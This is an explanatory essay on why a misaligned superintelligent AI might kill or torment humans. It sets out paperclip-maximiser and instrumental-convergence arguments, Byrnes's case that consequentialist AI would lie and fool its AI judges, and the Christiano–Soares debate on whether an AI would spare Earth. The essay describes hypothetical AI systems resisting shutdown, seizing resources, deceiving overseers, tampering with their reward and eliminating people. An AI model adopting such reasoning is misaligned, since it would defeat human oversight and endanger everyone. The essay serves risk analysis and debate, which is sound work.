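# Why failed AI systems would be indifferent or hostile toward humans

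## What it means for a failed AI to be indifferent or hostile

Researchers in AI safety call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from the ones its makers intended. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligent system, one more capable than people at nearly everything, could act on the wrong goals and resist correction. Some of those who worry most expect such a system to kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to AI development, describes extinction as the default outcome if governments do not intervene, and its research leadership puts the probability above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response.

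The forecast that failed AI systems would harm people rests mostly on indifference, not hatred. Nate Soares of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe does not require consciousness, hostility or an explicit intention to harm.

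Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, holds that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that "merely kills us", and that far fewer would lead to a fate worse than death. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, thinks such fates are more likely when an AI narrowly misses human values. Most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so an AI that misses by a wide margin is unlikely to want more of it. If training almost succeeds, suffering does matter to the AI's decisions, and a mistake could then leave the AI wanting to increase it. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering also finds it plausible that many near misses would produce much more suffering than a wide miss, although its author has no firm opinion on which is worse overall.

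Together, these arguments imply that an AI whose goals are far from human values will be indifferent to people and probably kill them, and that only a few particular failures lead to anything worse. This could be wrong if an AI with no interest in human welfare still has a use for minds that suffer, or finds that threatening people helps it get what it wants. Judging whether such cases count against the claim requires a fairly precise account of what the AI wants and how people could help or hinder it.

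### A goal as a scoring function

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. Someone saving for a house, for example, wants the money instrumentally. Very different terminal goals can lead to the same instrumental ones. DiGiovanni notes that an AI with terminal goals will have strong incentives to protect them from later modification. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, adds that settling space is an attractive subgoal for almost any powerful optimiser, because it brings control over the most resources. Humans could get in the way of either goal, so an AI can have reason to deal with them even if none of its terminal goals are about them.

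Writers on the subject usually represent a terminal goal as a function that assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. V is the function that scores outcomes by human values, and minus V is the same function with its sign reversed, so it scores the best outcomes lowest and the worst highest. This notation is an idealisation, because nobody has written V down, humanity may not have a single coherent V, and present-day neural networks do not contain a line of code that states their goal. It is still useful for distinguishing three failures that are all called "misaligned".

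Suppose an AI makes some product, in an amount P, and has three plans to choose from. If it leaves people alone, P is 90 and V is 20, since they live well. If it clears them away, P is 100 and V is 0, since nobody remains to fare well or badly. If it keeps them alive in misery, with their faces wired into smiles, P is 80 and V is −30. An AI that maximised P + V would leave people alone, for a score of 110 against 100 and 50. Now alter the term for human welfare:

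- **U = P + 0·V.** The weight on welfare is zero. The plans score 90, 100 and 80, and the AI clears people away.
- **U = P + V′**, where V′ counts smiles and gives the plans 20, 0 and 40. The weight is positive but the measure is distorted. The plans score 110, 100 and 120, and the AI keeps people alive and miserable.
- **U = P − V.** The weight is negative. The plans score 70, 100 and 110, and the AI again keeps people alive and miserable.

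The AIs' choices depend on the example's numbers, which are arbitrary. If the misery had meant 20 fewer units of product, the AI with the negative weight would have killed everyone too. But the example does show two AIs choosing the same plan for quite different reasons. One wants something from people but has a bad measure of it, while the other wants them to do badly.

A far miss is a failure in which the AI's goals have almost nothing to do with human values, as with the zero weight above. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. In a near miss the goals capture much of what people value but get something important wrong. (In aviation or medicine a near miss is an accident that narrowly failed to happen. Here the accident happens.)

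The metaphor of distance can mislead. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an article on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that alignment is not a single spectrum, and that most ways of having slightly human-like preferences would not get humanity even a slightly nice future. An AI that maximises minus V is hard to place on any such scale. It needs an exact picture of human values and is only one sign away from maximising V, but it uses that picture to act as far from human wishes as possible.

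### By-product, means, leverage, aim

There are four ways an AI can come to harm people, and they differ in what the harm does for the AI.

An indifferent AI would kill people as a by-product of taking the energy, land or matter they also need. The harm itself does nothing for the AI, which would lose nothing if people lived somewhere else. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth, and points to the energy in the biosphere as a reason.

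When harm is a means to an AI's goal, the AI benefits from using people or from removing them. It might use their bodies as raw material, or kill them because they could switch it off. It might also simulate human minds in enough detail to make the simulations conscious, to learn how people behave.

Harm is used as leverage when the harm, or the threat of it, is meant to change what someone else does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) distinguishes this from indifference. If only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other can extort concessions by threatening to bring about terrible things.

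A failed AI can also want to harm people as an end in itself, either because its goal is something like minus V or because training has left it with spite. Spite here means a terminal preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want.

A hostile AI, in the sense used here, has a reason to bring about what people disvalue *because* they disvalue it. In most cases, we can tell whether an AI is hostile by asking if it would act the same way if nobody minded, including the people affected. An AI that wanted people's atoms would carry on, and so would one that wanted people away from the off switch, so harm that is a by-product or a means counts as indifference. An AI making a threat would have no reason to carry it out, because the threat would not work, and an AI whose aim was whatever people disvalue would look for something they did mind. Harm used as leverage or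 pursued as an aim therefore counts as hostility.

Pain as a training signal is an awkward case for the test. If an AI built worker minds that learned through pain, the pain would work only because those minds disliked it. Still, the pain looks much more like a means than like leverage, because the AI would not be bargaining with anyone and would not object to a painless signal that worked as well.

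Hostility in this sense does not require anger or any other feeling. An AI that maximises minus V only has to compute which outcomes score highest. An AI whose terminal goals give human welfare zero weight can still act with hostility toward people. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips may calculate that threatening people will get it more paperclips. DiGiovanni observes that AIs in conflict may create disvalue as a tactic even when none of them has causing harm as a terminal goal.

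The AI that counts smiles is neither indifferent nor hostile. It gives weight to what happens to people, and their misery is a by-product of how it gets the smiles, not a goal. So by-product harm does not always come from indifference, which is one reason near misses need separate treatment.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Disvalue is negative value. The term covers outcomes worse than nothing existing, above all intense suffering. In the example, removing people brought V to zero, while keeping them in misery brought it to −30. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) groups human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as futures with roughly zero value. That description fits a far miss, provided the AI creates nothing that suffers.

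Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that a world can be worse than an empty one. They count a predominantly happy life as +1, a life that never exists as 0 and a predominantly unhappy life as −1, so a world in which the unhappy outnumber the happy has a negative total.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk criticizes this definition for grouping futures with nobody in them together with futures full of suffering. Two narrower terms have since come into use.

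An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which for Sotala and Gloor means vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) excludes present-day factory farming because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's term "hyperexistential risk" means a risk of any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

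Whether an outcome is an s-risk depends on how much suffering it contains, while whether it is a hyperexistential risk depends on how the whole outcome compares with extinction. The two are easy to confuse because the usual examples satisfy both. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that adds 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings to a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, or one for every ten billion. That is an s-risk, but on most ways of adding up welfare the future as a whole remains far better than extinction. It would not be an existential risk either, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes s-risks as a special class of existential risks. Conversely, an AI that tormented only the present human population for a few decades might do something worse than kill them without causing suffering on the astronomical scale of an s-risk.

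The case for ranking extinction and mass suffering separately starts from individual lives. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom judged it worse than death to be incontinent, dependent on a feeding tube or unable to get out of bed. Some countries allow voluntary euthanasia, and people use it. From this Sotala and Gloor infer a "hellish" degree of severity, one step beyond "terminal", that could apply to a civilisation as well as to a person. The survey recorded what patients expected such conditions to be like, so it is modest evidence, but it supports the claim that people consider some fates worse than death, which is enough to start the argument.

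Moral views differ on how bad an outcome with astronomical suffering would be. Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical, so that 10<sup>20</sup> miserable lives are as bad as 10<sup>20</sup> happy lives are good. They might accept astronomical suffering if it were an unavoidable part of producing even more happiness. Negative utilitarians give absolute priority to preventing suffering, or at least intense suffering. DiGiovanni describes an intermediate view, the Asymmetry, which holds that it is bad to create a life with more suffering than happiness, and at best neutral to create one with more happiness than suffering.

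Two people can agree about what AIs will probably do and still disagree about which failure to work on, because they differ on how much worse a hellish future would be than extinction. If a flourishing future scores 1, extinction 0 and a hellish future −1, then a 90 per cent chance of extinction lowers the expected score by 0.9 compared with certain flourishing, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of hell lowers it by 0.002. Someone who accepted those odds and that scale could mostly ignore hell. If hell scores −1,000 instead, the same one-in-a-thousand chance lowers the expected score by about 1.0, slightly more than the 90 per cent chance of extinction does.

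### Two existing classifications

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal also causes a great deal of suffering, and those responsible either do not care or are unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Agential s-risks arise when an agent wants to cause harm, and Baumann includes sadism, retribution and wartime threats in this category. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. His example is wild-animal suffering spread across many planets. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying because nothing observed suggests that such suffering is common in the universe.

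Gloor had divided bad AI outcomes two years earlier by how much control the makers had over the AI's goals. In "controlled AI gone bad", the makers give the AI exactly the goals they wanted, but those goals are bad. In "near misses", they know the risks and try to get things right, but make a mistake. In "uncontrolled AI", the system has goals that they never intended, or never intended to take over. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) vary this division, separating human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI that is faithful to society's present flawed values. They think AI governance has especially overlooked the last of these dangers.

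The four kinds of harm do not correspond to Gloor's categories, because he divides cases by who set the AI's goals, while the four kinds differ in the purpose of the harm.

| Kind of harm | What it does for the AI | Baumann's class | Cases in Gloor's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Nothing | Incidental | Controlled AI that tolerates suffering while it builds a happy civilisation; near misses that fill space with creatures in conditions wrongly specified as good for them |
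| Means | Supplies labour, information, material or safety | Incidental | Uncontrolled AI that builds worker minds able to suffer, or simulates the evolution of life |
| Leverage | Changes another agent's behaviour | Agential | None listed; the closest is war between uncontrolled AIs |
| Aim | Is what the AI wants | Agential | Controlled AI built by people who want to punish an outgroup |

In Gloor's list of scenarios, deliberate cruelty appears only where humans introduce it. He notes that none of his uncontrolled AI scenarios involves large amounts of suffering in the things the AI directly optimises for, and that the suffering comes from what the AI builds along the way. This agrees with the claim that a far miss bears people no ill will, but gives less support to the further claim that it would kill people and create nothing worse.

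Near misses are harder to place in Baumann's scheme. DiGiovanni lists them as agential, including an AI that cares about sentient minds but has a flawed conception of happiness. The essay on Reducing Suffering describes the misery in a similar case as "only incidental". It seems best to split near misses between the two categories, following Baumann's definitions. An AI whose goal has its sign reversed wants the harm, so its s-risk is agential. An AI that fills the universe with miserable minds, believing they are happy, is not trying to make anyone suffer, so the risk it poses is incidental, however much suffering results.

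## The paperclip maximiser and harm as a by-product

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the paperclip maximiser to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He thought a superintelligence could have a sole goal as arbitrary as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. He suggested that a well-meaning team of programmers could create such an AI by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would start turning first the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

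In a mailing list post in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that made endless paperclips. He has since complained that most people draw the wrong lesson from the example. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki article on the forum LessWrong, describes the version he says he intended. In it, the makers gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans, such as filling space with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Many readers instead imagine that somebody told the AI to make paperclips. Researchers call failing to instil the chosen goal a failure of inner alignment, and choosing a bad goal a failure of outer alignment.

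How likely the failure seems depends on which version one has in mind. In *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, No77e (2023) asked LessWrong users to explain Yudkowsky's complaint. One replied that nobody will ever train a paperclip maximiser, and that people who rightly dismiss the example may dismiss the whole risk with it. In another comment, a user suggested that if someone did choose a very stupid goal for a powerful AI, it would more likely be something like maximising happiness. Such a goal would be a near miss. Yudkowsky's version does not depend on anyone making a silly request.

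The best-known statement of the argument is in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft chapter for a book published in 2008: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." Yudkowsky was describing an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. It would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic coercion, so hostility would be a waste of effort.

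### From an arbitrary goal to extinction

The argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable AI could want almost anything.
2. Most of the things it could want have nothing to do with people.
3. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources, with continued existence and without rivals.
4. People use some of those resources, could switch the AI off and could build a rival to it.
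5. An AI that is powerful enough to override people, and has no reason to spare them, will therefore do things that kill them.

In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom called the claim that intelligence does not determine goals the orthogonality thesis. An agent can use its knowledge to predict the results of its actions, but its goals determine which results it prefers. A paperclip maximiser could understand human ethics well enough to predict every objection to its plans and still carry them out.

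A paperclip maximiser would not use its intelligence to pick a better goal either. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, and a maximiser that came to love poetry would make fewer paperclips. He also concluded that a superintelligence that started out friendly would have the same reason to stay friendly.

The orthogonality thesis establishes only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. The economist Bryan Caplan made this objection in a reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016). He thought that AI being "not automatically nice" was a weak reason to worry, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He thought Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which he found plausible.

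The claim that most possible goals would be bad for humans is meant to show that harm is likely, not just possible. MIRI's *The Problem*, an August 2025 statement written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Soares and Yudkowsky, compares possible goals to lottery tickets. If most tickets lose, a bad outcome is more likely than a good one, even though nobody knows which ticket humanity will draw. But the comparison treats an AI's goal as a random draw from everything an AI could want, and neither developers nor training selects goals that way. If training strongly favours goals of one kind, the number of other possible goals hardly matters. The case for expecting indifference therefore has to rest on what training does.

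Instrumental convergence is the tendency for different terminal goals to lead to the same instrumental ones. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it in his 2012 paper. The instrumental goals usually listed include staying in operation, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. MIRI illustrates the idea with an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is, and so is a person who tries to shut the AI down or change its goal. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being shut down, because the ball is less likely to reach the top if nothing is pushing it. Abstract goals have similar consequences. In an example from LessWrong, an AI whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, converts all available mass into computers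 to work on it.

MIRI gives three reasons why such an AI would kill people. People need air, sunlight, water and food, which are all matter or energy that the AI could use. They might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, so an AI that could easily remove them probably would. Even an AI with nothing to fear from people could kill them through industrial growth, because exponentially multiplying machinery might release enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

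The atoms in human bodies, the subject of Yudkowsky's sentence, would give a paperclip maximiser far less reason to kill people than its need for the planet or the threat of a rival. An adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for about four one-gram paperclips, so eight billion people would yield some 32 billion. The Earth is about a third iron and would yield roughly 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>. An AI that could use every element in the body would get more from each person, but all of humanity makes up less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass.

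Killing people to prevent a rival is a means, while overheating the planet they live on is a by-product, so both count as indifference.

Some economists' reasoning suggests that the AI would find people worth keeping. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more from overpowering the weaker one than from trading with it, and cites horses, which people replaced with cars. The reply seems right on this point, because Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading and assumes that each side keeps what it owns. The law also does not imply that a worker's output will be worth more than the land and energy needed to keep the worker alive.

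The reply depends on the AI being able to overpower people easily. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, which comes to nearly two centuries of thought a week. It grants that experiments would slow them down. An AI with a much smaller advantage might be just as indifferent to people but still have to trade with them, or wait.

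### What a weight of zero implies

The maximiser's goal in the earlier notation is U = P + 0·V, where P is now the number of paperclips. Suppose killing everyone would gain it exactly one paperclip, and tormenting everyone would use up the material for a thousand paperclips.

| Plan | Change in paperclips | Change in the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | +1 | +1 |
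| Kill everyone painfully, at the same cost | +1 | +1 |
| Keep everyone alive in torment | −1,000 | −1,000 |

In this example, the AI kills eight billion people for one paperclip because it places no value on their lives. Doubling the population would not change its decision. If the AI valued a person living well at even a billionth of a paperclip, eight billion of them would be worth eight paperclips, more than the one it would gain by killing them, and it would leave them alone. But the real gain from taking over the Earth would be vastly more than one paperclip, so it is harder to say whether a tiny concern for people would save them.

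Torment comes last because it uses resources without advancing the AI's goal. Keeping people alive takes food and energy, and hurting them takes machinery, all of which could go into paperclips. An indifferent AI would not give up a single paperclip to cause that misery, whereas an AI whose goal was minus V might give up a thousand.

A paperclip maximiser gives no weight to welfare, so it would score a painless and a painful way of killing everyone the same if both yielded the same number of paperclips. If the painful method yielded one more, the AI would choose it. It would also create minds that suffer if they helped production, but it would have no reason to cause suffering that didn't help.

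LessWrong concludes that an AI without benevolence toward humans would be almost as dangerous as one designed to be malevolent. That is fair if danger means the chance that everyone dies, since a paperclip maximiser and an AI that hated people might both kill everyone. But a malevolent AI would have a reason to keep its victims alive, so the conclusion is wrong if danger includes outcomes worse than extinction.

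### Whether training produces unbounded goals

The paperclip maximiser's goal has no upper limit, which raises the question of why a real system would have such an extreme goal. Someone who needs a hundred paperclips buys a box and doesn't try to get more.

Limiting an AI's goal may not be enough to make it safe. Take an AI that wants a hundred paperclips and tries to make success as likely as it can. After making them, it might estimate a 99.9 per cent chance that it has a hundred and will keep them. If taking control of the planet would raise that to 99.99 per cent, an AI that cares about nothing else would take control. To be safe, it would also need a disposition to stop when the result is good enough, or some concern for side effects.

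MIRI argues that such dispositions will be hard to preserve in a superintelligence because solving long problems is essentially the same as pursuing goals. Plans keep going wrong, so a system that completes projects lasting years has to notice obstacles, find ways around them and not give up. MIRI compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which constantly changes its tactics but never its objective. Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win, and it has no feelings about its opponent.

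Stockfish is a less frightening example than MIRI intends, however. It pursues a win relentlessly but has no goals outside the game. It does not try to obtain a faster computer or stop a losing opponent from unplugging it. MIRI's observation about long projects supports persistence within a task more directly than it supports an open-ended desire about the future of the universe. The difference between the two shrinks as tasks grow, because an AI that runs a company for ten years has to treat electricity, money, laws, competitors and its own off switch as part of its problem.

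Another doubt is whether an AI that learns from reward would keep pursuing a goal in the outside world. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* describes a "delusion box" thought experiment, in which certain AIs of this kind prefer to tamper with their own inputs so that the reward appears high. Such an AI abandons the objective that the reward was meant to encourage. It would have less use for the solar system's matter than a paperclip maximiser, though it might still try to stop anyone from interfering with its box.

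### Whether a far miss fits systems trained on people

MIRI argues that training shapes a system's behaviour but does not reliably instil the goal behind it. On this view, an AI could end up with a goal that has nothing to do with people, though that seems an odd result of training on an enormous amount of human writing and then on human judgements of its answers. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but left them with a liking for things that used to go along with that, such as sweet and fatty food. Once people could manufacture junk food, satisfying that liking no longer reliably helped them leave descendants. MIRI expects AIs to acquire similarly unpredictable proxies for what developers reward.

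This explains how a goal could go wrong, but a proxy usually keeps some connection to its target, just as sugar is still food. If developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, one obvious proxy is high ratings. An AI that wanted high ratings would have a goal that involved people, or at least something that gives ratings. It might not treat people well, and might prefer simulated raters that were easier to please, but its goal would still be closer to what the developers intended than the paperclip maximiser's is. MIRI's account of training therefore gives more reason to expect that AIs will have the wrong goals than to expect that those goals will have nothing to do with people.

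### Byrnes's case for ruthlessness

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that we should expect dangerous indifference from artificial superintelligence (ASI), while granting that present language models mostly do not show it. Byrnes works on the safety of "brain-like" AI, which would learn and plan by methods quite different from a language model's. He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that would lie, cheat and steal whenever it was selfishly useful, with "callous indifference" to whether anyone lives or dies.

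Byrnes writes the essay as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who objects that nearly all known minds, human or artificial, are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees that ruthlessness would be strange to expect of a mind picked at random, but replies that minds do not arise that way. An AI that can found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific fields, must have some method of finding actions that work, and he thinks only two are practical.

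An AI can be consequentialist, which here means that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, produces such agents, as do algorithms that plan using a model of the world. Byrnes says that researchers who built these systems before the rise of language models found them ruthless by default, exploiting any loophole in the objective. He calls the algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". Given the harmless idea that it is good for a human to be happy, they maximise the probability that the human is happy, which makes forcibly drugging the human look like a good plan. Similarly, they turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

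Alternatively, an AI can imitate people by learning to predict what a skilled person would do and then doing it. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities this way, from their initial training on human text, and that they are not ruthless because the people they imitate are not.

He thinks that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans have already written, and someone will reach superintelligence with a different kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. If language models do get that far, he thinks it will be because someone has added the full power of consequentialism to them. He expects ruthlessness in both cases, unless researchers invent a way to prevent it. Evolution prevented it in humans by giving them social instincts, but nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for an AI.

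Many people who worry about AI do not share this expectation. Byrnes distinguishes his own camp from a larger one that puts the chance of extinction between 5 and 50 per cent. In his account, which he admits is a caricature, its members treat ruthless superintelligence as an odd hypothetical, or as the result of carelessness, competition or bad actors, and worry at least as much about bioterrorism and dictatorship.

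### Replies to Byrnes

The most important reply is that consequentialism need not be ruthless, since people plan for the future without being sociopaths. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader expected that a language model could pursue goals the way a decent scientist or entrepreneur does. Developers would use character training, which teaches a model to behave like a particular kind of person, and would keep reinforcing that character as the model learned. The reader thought this was more than 50 per cent likely to produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence.

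In answer, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box, without human input, for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks what it would take for them to invent whole new sciences, as humans have since 30,000 BC. They would have to change their own weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, and they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. He thinks this would amount to an objective function. As the models learned more from it, the good character they had absorbed from human text would make up a smaller and smaller share of what they were.

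He thinks repeating the character training would not help for long, because it relies on patterns in human writing. If everyone who ever wrote "I'm gonna be honest" had then told a lie, training a model on a promise to be honest would teach it to lie. The further the weights drift from the original text, the less reason there is to expect such promises to work as intended. Developers could instead have a fixed AI judge reward good conduct, but he expects that a strong learner would find ways to fool the judge, and that the drift would outweigh a weak push from the judge.

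Another reader pointed out that the judgement of other humans helped people evolve to be nice, and suggested that equally capable AIs could judge one another in the same way. Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy any nice behaviour that is rewarded, so the reward does not favour a sincerely nice agent over a clever imitator. He added that he was assuming nobody could read the AI's thoughts, which is a large assumption because a judge that could see motives as well as actions could penalise ruthless motives directly.

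Two other parts of the argument look weak. The first is the claim that imitation and consequentialism are the only routes. When a reader asked why they should be, Byrnes mentioned conventional programming, which he does not expect to lead to superintelligence, and said he would probably have heard of any other plausible approach, which is only weak evidence. The second is the claim that consequentialist systems are ruthless by default. His evidence comes largely from agents that began with no knowledge of people, but the dispute is about how far it applies to an agent that starts out as an imitation of people. Settling that would require a system that Byrnes thinks nobody can build out of a language model.

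Even if Byrnes is right, his argument supports only part of the paperclip story. It gives a reason to expect an AI to pursue its objective by any means available, but much less reason to expect any particular objective. The AI that drugs people to make them happy is ruthless, but its goal is still centred on people, so it is a near miss in the terms used here. For an AI to become a paperclip maximiser, the objective that takes over must also leave out human welfare completely. Byrnes's idea that good character gets diluted does not quite imply this, because a diluted concern for people could still give their welfare a very small, nonzero weight.

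## Whether a nearly indifferent AI would let people live

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, doubts that an AI would give human welfare a weight of exactly zero. He debated this with Soares in 2023, in the comments under the latter's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano agreed that nothing guarantees an AI will care about other beings, but he objected to the stronger suggestion that it would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

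Christiano pointed out that humans care slightly about weaker creatures getting what they want. People kill cows when it helps them get something, but they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thought humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of any weak agents that exist. Christiano called this "kindness". Soares thought the word had too many other associations and renamed it pseudokindness. An AI's degree of pseudokindness is the share of its resources it would devote to letting existing weaker agents have what they want. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought a share on that scale might save humanity, because sparing people would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources.

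### The price of sparing Earth

In a comment on Soares's earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of that gain would come from saving time. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow down or build elsewhere. Christiano estimated the delay at about a month. So did another participant, who assumed the AI could start with the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, where low gravity and the lack of an atmosphere make it easier to launch material.

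Delay puts some galaxies out of reach because the universe is expanding. Something that left Earth today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year a year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of distance, a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16 billion of the reachable universe, and a month's delay about 1 part in 60 billion.

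An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could therefore wait about five years. One willing to give up only a trillionth could wait two days, which is not enough if sparing people would delay it by a month. A trillionth might be enough if the delay were only hours or days, as Christiano thought MIRI's picture of very rapid progress implied.

An AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to people might also not leave them where they are. Ryan Greenblatt compared the options in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He thinks preserving Earth's environment would take the most resources, though still probably less than a billionth of the AI's total. Keeping people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might take about a trillionth.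 An AI with very little concern for people might settle for the option that takes the fewest resources.

All of this assumes that the AI is patient. If it preferred paperclips now to paperclips later, it would lose much more by waiting a month. For example, an AI that valued things one per cent less for each year of delay would lose, in that month, about a twelfth of one per cent of the value of everything it cared about.

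| Annual discount rate | Share of total value lost by waiting a month |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 part in 60 billion |
| 0.01% | About 1 part in 120,000 |
| 1% | About 1 part in 1,200 |
| 10% | About 1 part in 120 |

A discount rate of one per cent, which would be modest for a human investor, raises the value an AI would lose by sparing Earth by a factor of about 50 million. At that rate, even an AI willing to use a millionth of its resources on people would not wait in order to spare them. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would gain less from a plan that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

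### Sunlight and a billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that AIs won't leave Earth alone just because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share of its energy to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse.

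The essay makes a narrower point than a direct reply to Christiano would, though it looks like one. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. He argues that being able to afford something easily is no reason to buy it, so an AI that doesn't care about people will not spare them just because it has vast resources. Christiano accepts this, but the two disagree about whether an AI is likely to have any wish to spare people.

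Sunlight would also be a small part of what an AI gave up by sparing humans. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the LessWrong version of his essay, Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star would take far less than 10<sup>−20</sup> of all galactic resources. An AI confined to one star might notice the missing light, but the delay at the start would matter far more once it had spread to other galaxies.

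### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Christiano found it odd to be confident that AIs would have less than a trillionth of this kind of concern, when humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, have more than a millionth. Such slight concern would use so few resources that it would hardly be a handicap, so evolution or training would be unlikely to remove it. He also expected AIs to have many loosely connected preferences, so each AI would have many chances to end up with a kind one. AIs learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and developers reward AIs for appearing kind.

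One example is weak evidence, and it would be weaker if people had chosen to ask about the trait because humans have it. Humans like art, but that's a poor reason to expect AIs to like it. Christiano thinks kindness is different because any species that built an AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it.

Yudkowsky's answer, as Christiano summarised it, is that human kindness resulted from a long series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, tended to live near their allies and used empathy to predict one another. On this view, another evolved species might have about a 5 per cent chance of ending up nice, and an AI trained by present methods would have almost none. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, that if ten separate things made humans kinder, then kindness has many possible causes and other minds will probably have some of their own.

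Christiano took one argument against his view more seriously. Evolution shaped human kindness when people weren't smart enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers will keep training AIs after they become smart. Christiano thought continued training would remove kindness only if being kind made the AI do worse on the training tasks. He agreed that the AI would eventually stop being kind if training often included such tasks.

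A reader of Greenblatt's essay questioned what caring "slightly" means. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and has no wish for variety, spends their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than one per cent of it on apples. Likewise, an AI could prefer people to be alive but never devote any resources to them, because it always had another use for those resources that it valued more.

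The size of the universe makes this objection much stronger. If the AI could reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, losing one part in 60 billion of that would mean losing over a billion stars. An AI that valued human survival as much as the paperclips it could make from a thousand stars would care about people a great deal by ordinary standards, but it would still not wait a month to let them live.

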